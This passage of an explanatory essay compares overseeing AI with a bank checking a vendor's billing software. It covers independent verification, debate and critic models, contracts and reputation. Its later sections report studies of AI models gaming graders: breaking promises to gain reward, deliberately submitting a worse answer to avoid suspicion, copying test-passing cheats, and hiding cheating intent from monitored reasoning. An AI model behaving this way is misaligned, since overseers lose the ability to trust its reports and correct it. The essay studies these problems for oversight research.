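The bank could use the same method for part of its program, for example by asking for a proof that no customer ever pays a fee on a cancelled payment. Because that statement covers the whole program, proving it would rule out the double fee for every possible input, however many modules the fault ran through. But, as with the agents' contracts, someone has to think of cancelled payments first. A full formal description of the bank's billing would need every tariff, discount and exception, including the rule for merged accounts. No library of vetted definitions contains those rules, and writing them all down might take the bank as long as writing the program.

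## Using a second expert to find the fault

A client who can neither read a program nor describe everything it should do can still pay someone else to look for faults in it. NASA has done this for decades, and *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) describes how it works. The customer hires a second contractor, which receives drafts of the developer's documents and code throughout the project and reports problems to the customer and the developer at the same time. The second contractor decides what to examine and has its own budget, so the developer cannot direct its work or cut its funding. Its staff have not worked on the software, so they are less likely to share the developer's assumptions.

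In one case, verifiers examined the rules for how the Space Station's software should recover from faults on a communications line. The rules were long English sentences full of "and" and "or". The verifiers rewrote them as a table, then as a formal model that a tool could check, and found combinations of conditions for which the rules gave more than one recovery action. The rules made sense only if the software applied them in the order the document listed them, and the document didn't say so. Programmers who tested their code against the document could have missed this.

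It is less clear how much the practice improves finished software. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compared four programs that Computer Sciences Corporation wrote around 1980 to support NASA satellites. Two of the projects had a separate team that checked the requirements and design, ran its own tests, and reported every error it found but did not fix any. Requirements errors, as a share of the errors found after coding began, were 84 to 90 percent lower in those two projects than in the earlier pair. But errors involving several components, the kind most like the bank's double fee, made up no smaller a share of design errors than before. The finished programs also had no fewer errors in operation.

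The two projects together cost about 85 percent more than the earlier pair, although the checking team added only 16 to 18 percent to the development effort. Dealing with the checkers slowed the developers down, and the customer had twice as many complaints and conflicts to handle. Page admitted that the company made many mistakes in this first attempt, but expected the method to be worthwhile on larger projects and on flight software. The checkers worked for the same contractor as the developers, so they were not fully independent.

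*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports a better result. Two groups built a product from the same requirements, and the group with independent verifiers found errors earlier, removed them faster and delivered a more robust system. But there was only one group with verifiers and one without, so the difference could have come from the programmers. Simula's four companies also worked from one specification, without verifiers, and their systems differed greatly. The financial return is also uncertain. A presentation by Dulos, Inc. quotes a 2008 NASA study that found returns of between 1.5 and 12 times the cost and no common way of calculating them.

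NASA has good reason to pay anyway. Verifying the Space Shuttle's software cost about $3.2 million a year in the 1990s, while replacing a shuttle would have cost about $2 billion. But *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014) reports that the agency chose 17 projects for verification that year and could afford to verify only 13.

### When the two firms disagree

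Suppose the bank hires a second firm, which reports that the billing program charges two fees for a cancelled payment. The vendor denies it. The bank can settle this without understanding the code. It can ask the second firm for a set of transactions that produces the double fee, run the program on them and look at the invoice.

If the firm reports that the program charges merged accounts the older tariff and the vendor replies that it should, running the program won't help, because both agree about what it does. Someone at the bank has to know which tariff the bank wants. If the firm says that the code will be hard to change in two years, the bank can't test the claim now, and knowing what it wants won't settle it. The bank has to decide which expert to trust, or pay a third.

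The bank must also decide which faults are worth repairing. Easterbrook points out that the developer wants to finish on time and within budget, while the verifier's job is to find errors and risks, so they conflict whenever a repair would take time or money. Keeping them apart would not solve this, because it would cut off the constant feedback between the two organisations, which the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) concluded is the most valuable part of verification. The customer therefore has to let the firms work together without letting the verifier become a second developer. On the Space Station, the verifiers never gave the developers a verifier-written version of a specification to use, because the verifiers would then have been checking their own work.

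### Debate, down to one invoice

Debate is meant to reduce a dispute to something as easy to judge as a single invoice. In the scheme Irving and colleagues proposed, two models play a zero-sum game. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.

Suppose one model, Alice, calculates that the bank's fees for March total €51,200 across 1,024 customers, and another model, Bob, marks that total as wrong. The judge can work out one customer's fee by hand, but not all 1,024.

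1. Alice gives separate totals for the first 512 customers and the other 512, and the judge checks that they add up to €51,200.
2. Bob chooses the half whose total he says is wrong.
3. Alice divides that half in two, and Bob chooses again.
4. After ten choices only one customer is left, and the judge works out that customer's fee.

If Alice's first total is wrong, at least one of her two subtotals must be wrong, so Bob can trace the error to a single customer if he knows the right fees. With a million customers, he would need to make only 20 choices. If all her figures are right, he has no error to trace. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers, with a judge who only has to add, subtract and test one number at the end.

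If Alice divides the total by customer, a judge who sees one customer's transactions and fee can notice that a cancelled payment cost the customer twice. The judge could not notice this from one module of the program.

Bob only has to refute one of Alice's points, however many she makes, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered. The exchange stays short because it follows only one of the possible lines of argument.

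### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues explain the power of debate with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. By itself, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If Alice can supply evidence x, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a round trip through a network. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice is right when

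there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = "yes"

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

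Bob's reply lets the judge decide claims it could not check alone. For example, if Alice claims that a network has no round trip, Bob can prove her wrong by producing one. If he produces none, Alice wins.

This is fair only if Bob would have found a route had there been one. The theorem guarantees that he would, because it assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge always applies H correctly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identify the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious restriction, since the honest side might have to simulate an exponential number of steps.

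### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates, many about physics problems, in which people served as judges and debaters. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and used ambiguous words whose meaning they settled later. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for these tactics. For example, a model's opponent could question a saved copy of the model. The copy doesn't know which point the debate went on to examine, so it can't choose whichever meaning has become convenient.

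They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false conclusion in which both sides knew there was an error but neither knew where it was.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing something about the factors that nobody can easily work out. The dishonest debater can then divide either range again, and the honest one still can't locate the false claim.

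Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. But for every physics question they had been studying, they could construct a dishonest argument that they could not tell apart from an honest one. The dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if that answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. The debater never has to know which sub-claims are false.

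Suppose such an argument has 100 steps, one of them false. The honest critic can say only that each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the judge examines one step, there is a 99 percent chance that the step is correct, and the judge then can't tell the argument from a nearly identical one with no flaw. The judge must examine 95 steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw, so the debate saves almost no work.

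The bank faces a similar problem when every module of its program passes its tests but the combined program produces the wrong total for March. Everyone knows there is a fault, but nobody can say which part contains it. Unlike an argument about an iceberg, though, the program can be run to locate the error. If the bank knows what the fees should be, it can run the program on half the customers, then on half of those, and see each time where the error remains.

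The flaws are also in different places. With the double fee, the mistake is the belief that the modules together charge the right fees. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, a debater can attack this kind of belief by disputing, in any round, whether the answers so far support the conclusion. Bob could use that rule against the double fee if he had thought of cancelled payments, but it would not help him find a false step among a hundred plausible ones.

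### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his figure is too high or too low. They repeat this with the sub-claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge. In the last round, the score is

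Alice's reward = s × (verdict − Bob's probability)

where s is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high", and the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob loses whatever she gains. Earlier rounds work in much the same way, but they test Bob's probability for a claim against his own probabilities for its parts.

Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says "too high", she loses 0.1 nine times out of ten and gains 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Saying "too low" also averages zero, so she gains nothing from hiding a flaw that she can't find either.

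Bob can't simply doubt everything. If all ten sub-claims are true and he gives each a 50 percent chance, Alice says "too low" and gains 0.5. But he loses little by doubting each one slightly. He can give each true sub-claim a 90 percent chance and maintain that exactly one of the ten is false. Alice gains only 0.1 by correcting him, but if her conclusion requires all ten to be true, his position implies that the conclusion is certainly false.

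Alice therefore needs an argument that small doubts cannot overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. If a conclusion needs all ten sub-claims, ρ is 10. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4.

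A program that works only if all fifty of its parts work is like the ten sub-claims, and the method saves little work compared with checking every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model defending its code should supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one does little harm. For claims that depend on every step, such as mathematical ones, they suggest machine-checked proofs in Lean and debate for the rest.

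They prove that an honest Alice earns a guaranteed reward, whatever Bob does, if she has a stable argument and can answer all of its sub-claims. They also prove that against any dishonest Alice, some Bob does well on average without much more computing power than she has. This second result doesn't require stability. If Alice is right but has only an unstable argument, she loses, so the client will refuse some good work but should seldom accept bad work.

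The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses the true answers to construct him. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so training would have to find him some other way. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each verdict. It also assumes the human judge's final answers are correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to later work. Bob's extra effort may grow more than eightfold with each sub-claim Alice adds to a round, so she can use only a few at a time. The researchers don't know whether another method could work without stability.

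The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three other researchers found the error, corrected it and became co-authors.

### Critics that look for bugs

So far, models have been more useful as critics with no opponent to answer them. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code. Contractors planted bugs in programs and described them, which gave the model examples of good criticism. When the code contained mistakes that another model had made on its own, human raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the reviewers, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

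Critics have since found bugs in Lean's proof checkers. Critics playing the role of a demanding client have also helped agents complete more freelance projects, although the published scores don't separate the critic's contribution from that of better models. Neither case shows what share of faults the critics missed, and a critic trained on much the same text as the programmer may miss the same faults the programmer does.

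An overseer can dismiss a false alarm with little effort if the critic has to supply an input that makes the program fail, because she can run the program on that input. False alarms take more effort to dismiss when the complaint is about design or what the client wanted, because she then has to judge the criticism itself.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues tested debate using a small neural network as the judge. It was trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, and with six random pixels it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a dishonest one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of the images. The dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest one won only 74.4 percent. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the evidence was as reliable as a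 program's output.

People are harder to persuade of claims they don't already believe. Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing beliefs, in people who knew that a model was usually right. They gave 192 participants four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model, an early version of ChatGPT, was right on three of the four.

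Participants were right 55 percent of the time before they talked to the model and 71 percent afterwards. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting its answer every time. The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73 percent and the others 69, a difference too small to establish an overall benefit. But those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where an overseer needs help.

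That comparison was not part of the original plan, and it used two opposing arguments without replies, which is much less than a debate. Still, it suggests that the second expert should speak before the judge has settled on an answer. The second experiment tested a different kind of help. People researched a model's long answers online, and the group that also had the model's guidance on how to check its claims did no better overall.

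Hearing from only one expert may become riskier as the expert improves. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges heard a single model argue for an answer that was wrong about half the time. When the model was stronger, the judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate.

Recchia and colleagues say a judge would ideally start without an opinion and not know which side the model under review favours. The bank could get close to this by removing the firms' names from their reports and assigning the decision to staff who have never worked with the vendor. An overseer who uses the same model every day will find this harder, because she usually sees its answer first and has seen it be right many times.

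## Contracts, reputation and the motive to hide faults

A vendor often knows about faults in its program that no second firm would find, so the cheapest check would be for the vendor to report them. Its willingness to do so depends partly on how the client pays.

### Fixed prices and hourly rates

Clients buy most custom software under either a fixed-price contract, which sets one sum for the finished program, or a time-and-materials contract, which sets a rate for the vendor's hours. Suppose the vendor expects the bank's billing program to take 1,000 hours, and each hour costs the vendor €50. The bank can offer €60,000 for the whole job or €60 an hour.

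| What happens | Fixed price: bank pays | Fixed price: vendor's profit | Hourly: bank pays | Hourly: vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work takes 1,000 hours | €60,000 | €10,000 | €60,000 | €10,000 |
| It takes 300 hours more | €60,000 | −€5,000 | €78,000 | €13,000 |
| The vendor skips 100 hours of testing | €60,000 | €15,000 | €54,000 | €9,000 |

Under a fixed price, the vendor pays for overruns and gains by skimping on anything the bank won't notice before paying, such as the readability of the code. If the bank pays by the hour instead, it covers the overruns, and the vendor gains by working slowly or adding unnecessary work.

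The contract also affects what the vendor has reason to disclose. Suppose one of its programmers notices the double fee for cancelled payments just before delivery. Under a fixed price, the vendor would have to repair the fault without extra pay if it reported it. Under an hourly rate, the bank pays for the repair, so the vendor loses little by mentioning the fault, but it has more reason to hide that a job took twice as long as it should have. Studies of these contracts have mostly measured profit, quality and overruns, which are only indirect evidence of how often vendors conceal problems.

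*The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* argues that software quality is higher on fixed-price projects because vendors have more to lose on them and so assign better-trained staff. Vendors may still be tempted to skimp. If the client finds a fault in the acceptance test, a fixed-price vendor has to fix it without extra pay, but a fault that appears two years later may cost the vendor nothing. A fixed price therefore encourages vendors to be careful only as far as the client can check their work.

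Gopal and colleagues (2003), in *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, examined 93 projects by a leading Indian vendor. Uncertain requirements, team size and resource shortages helped explain which contract the two sides chose. The choice affected the vendor's profit, and *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* notes that vendors have earned more on average from hourly contracts. Because different kinds of project get different contracts, it is hard to tell how much the contract itself changes a vendor's behaviour.

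A mathematical model in *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing* suggests fixed prices for many simple, short projects. Hourly rates work well for more complex projects if the client can audit the work efficiently and effectively. A client who can't audit that way has no good contract for a complex project, and an AI overseer is in a similar position.

### What a reputation is worth

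A client that trusts its vendor may accept an hourly rate without much auditing. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote customised software. Nobody knows how difficult such a project is until work begins, and when it runs late each side can blame the other, so the contract gives little protection. A fixed price protects the client from a vendor that lets costs run over, but it leaves the vendor with all the risk and gives the client a reason to misbehave, perhaps by demanding extra features.

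According to Olken's *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* (2008), this implies that hourly contracts should be more common when the vendor has worked for the client before, belongs to the same parent company, or has been in business for a long time, since bad firms tend not to survive. Banerjee and Duflo found that the original contracts and the results of renegotiation varied with firms' characteristics in ways that suggest reputation matters. But an older firm may also be better at estimating and programming, so its age may reflect skill as well as honesty.

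Olken also gives a simple model of how reputation keeps a vendor careful. The client stops buying high-quality work for good after one bad delivery. Good work costs the vendor G per job and bad work costs nothing. The client pays a price p, which can be at most H, the value of good work to the client. After each job there is a chance λ that the relationship ends for some other reason. A vendor that always does good work expects to earn (p − G)/λ in total, while one that cheats earns p once, so good work pays if

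(p − G)/λ ≥ p

Since p cannot exceed H, such a price exists only if λ ≤ 1 − G/H. If good work costs €60,000 and is worth €100,000 to the bank, reputation can keep the vendor careful as long as the chance of the relationship ending after each job is no more than 40 percent. Reputation gives the vendor no reason to be careful on a single job with no prospect of another. The model also assumes that the client always notices bad work, even if the client can't prove it in court.

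Trust seems to help whichever side carries more risk. Gopal and Koka studied 105 projects by an Indian vendor in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*. They found that relationships built on qualities such as trust and flexibility went with higher profits only under fixed prices, and with better quality only under hourly rates. Rai, Maruping and Venkatesh (2009), in *Offshore Information Systems Project Success*, studied 155 projects that American firms outsourced to one Indian vendor. Trust, information sharing and joint problem solving went with smaller overruns and more satisfied clients, even after the researchers allowed for contract terms and project difficulty. Project success may explain some of the trust, since clients probably trust a vendor more when a project is going well.

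These results fit Dibbern and colleagues' finding that the client's extra costs mostly arose without any threat of opportunism. Much of the evidence from outsourcing is therefore about honest misunderstanding. An overseer can learn a good deal from it about the cost of explaining something like an old tariff, but very little about a worker who knows of a fault and hides it. Interviews would also miss any fault that was successfully hidden, because the client would not know about it.

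### Gaps in contracts and in rewards

An AI model isn't paid, so its nearest equivalent to a contract is the reward it receives in training, which often depends on the finished result and so resembles a fixed price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that rewards have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. A complete contract would state what the vendor receives for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can foresee all the circumstances, writing them down is expensive, and a court couldn't verify some of them.

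People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. A vendor that notices the contract doesn't mention cancelled payments may say nothing if raising the subject would reveal something that weakens its position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this kind of bargaining carries over less obviously to AI. But they expect conflicts of interest even in ordinary systems once a model's reward differs from what people want, and they call such systems weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system would also try to manipulate people or change its own reward.

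When only part of a job can be measured, economists sometimes advise weakening the reward for that part. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, will spend less time on creative problem solving. Similarly, a stronger reward for passing tests might make a coding model worse at everything the tests leave out. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests, which is consistent with this effect but doesn't show what caused the problems.

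In one of the paper's examples, a worker is paid for every box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in her way, she walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but courts, customs and her own conscience supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that alignment will require machines that can take norms outside their reward into account, as the worker does.

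Language models have already learned a lot about such norms, and a model could easily predict that the owner wants the vase intact. That prediction may or may not change what the model does.

### A dispute over economic theory

Economists have written a lot about the principal-agent problem. In outsourcing, the client is the principal and the vendor is the agent. Christiano described a future in which some AI systems seek influence, game whatever standard people apply and eventually cause people to lose control. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear doesn't fit the literature on agency failures. Stuart Armstrong answered in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) that most of that work is based on the assumption that institutions can detect and punish abuses, and that we can't count on such institutions with powerful AI.

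Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that economists' findings don't transfer easily to AI. Economists' models seldom include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and the results are brittle. Economists also usually measure failure by the agency rent, the extra that an agent earns because the principal can't observe everything it does, and this measure is too narrow. Carlier and Davidson still thought new models of rents could help estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents might gain. One commenter on their article found this more exciting than the existing results, because the principal-agent model might be useful even if most of what economists have proved with it is not.

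Another commenter on the article asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents at all if agents compete for the work. The reply began with perfect monitoring, where the contract can simply punish an agent whenever it shirks. With imperfect monitoring, careful work pays if

chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ saving from careless work

If carelessness saves the vendor €10,000 and the bank detects it half the time, the vendor must stand to lose at least €20,000 if caught. A contract can impose this loss as a penalty, without giving the vendor a rent (profit beyond what it could earn elsewhere). But if the vendor has no money to pay a penalty, the bank has to make the contract valuable enough that losing it would cost the vendor €20,000. If competition removed that rent, the vendor would no longer have a reason to be careful.

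The disagreement about AI is partly about how this calculation applies to a model. A vendor that is caught loses money or business, but it isn't clear what a model loses. During training, a low score changes the model. After training, the threat of a low score deters the model only if it cares about scores, future changes to itself, or something else its users can affect. Armstrong therefore seems right that the existing results aren't enough to reassure us, though they don't show that models will be dishonest either. To find out whether they will be, researchers have to test what models pursue.

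### Models that side with the grader

When the acceptance test measures what the bank wants, a vendor that cares only about passing it will deliver the same program as one that cares about the bank's business. The same is true of models. To tell the two motives apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

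Researchers trained two copies of the same model on large sets of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The researchers ran this experiment on early and late versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

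| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise if the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so it was not simply failing to understand what a promise requires. It therefore differed from a programmer in India who had never heard of the older tariff. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

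Højmark and colleagues also used harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and European law during training. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others.

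These were intermediate versions of an older model, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often current products behave this way. The invented documents may also have had side effects. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, possibly because they drew attention to honesty. But the experiment is good evidence that training for ability alone can make a model more responsive to its grader than to the people it works for.

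Some reports also describe outright concealment. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Dibbern and colleagues describe nothing like this at the German bank.

### Cheating after a rejection

When agents share their work, one agent's dishonesty can affect the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The bank would create the same situation if its acceptance test contained a wrong fee. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required agents to stop and explain if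 they couldn't complete the task.

In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not always prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

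Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. Agents may treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and the record also gives them a method that passes the test. Both probably matter. Changing only the label on a cheat changed how many agents copied it, which supports the first explanation. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second.

A warning from an honest agent sharply reduced cheating if it came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But in a separate experiment, 82 percent cheated despite a warning when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

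Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent versus 32 percent. Losing a worker's memory between tasks is a drawback when that memory includes knowledge such as the bank's tariffs, but here it reduced the carryover of cheating.

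The results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often such cheating starts in real projects. They do suggest that shared records, which helped Xue and colleagues' agents build programs together, can also spread cheating. An overseer could keep the facts and agreements in the record and remove rejected code, though Vaid has not tested whether this stops the spread.

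### Logs, reruns and retraining

Someone overseeing an AI can log every message, command and draft, whereas the bank sees mostly progress reports and finished code. With such a log, Banerjee and Duflo's clients could have settled many arguments about who caused a delay. Logs are less reliable as evidence of motive. Højmark and colleagues report that monitoring Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity revealed signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it.

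She can also give the same task to fresh copies of a model and change one circumstance at a time, as Vaid did and as Højmark and colleagues did. A bank can't make its vendor forget a project and do it again under a different contract. Reruns are less informative if the model recognises them as tests. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

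A developer can retrain a model that behaves badly, while a client can only penalise or replace a vendor. But if the model is optimising for its grader's approval, retraining may teach it only what the grader now checks. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in their reasoning. This is a good reason to reserve some checks for measurement and never train on them. A bank that rents a model can log its actions and repeat tasks, but it usually depends on the developer for retraining.

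The overseer of an AI model lacks a worker with something to lose. A court can make a vendor pay damages, but an AI model owns nothing it could pay with. The bank might sue the developer, which has money and a reputation to protect, but that would affect the model only through the training the developer gives it. Reputation has the same limitation. In Olken's economic model, the vendor works carefully because it expects further orders. A copy of an AI model that stops when its task is finished can expect no further orders, so it lacks this motive unless it cares about what happens afterwards. Customers can still avoid an AI model with a bad record, which gives its developer a reason to improve it.

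Training may substitute for this fear, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test when it had nothing obvious to gain. But an overseer can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it was being honest for honesty's sake or because it expected a grader to reward honesty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest looking for signals that would hinder a badly aligned system in pursuing its goals. Human correction would change the plans of such a system more than those of a well-aligned one, so a willingness to ask for correction might indicate good alignment. They add that an overseer would have to consider which decisions the system was willing to submit, not just count its requests.
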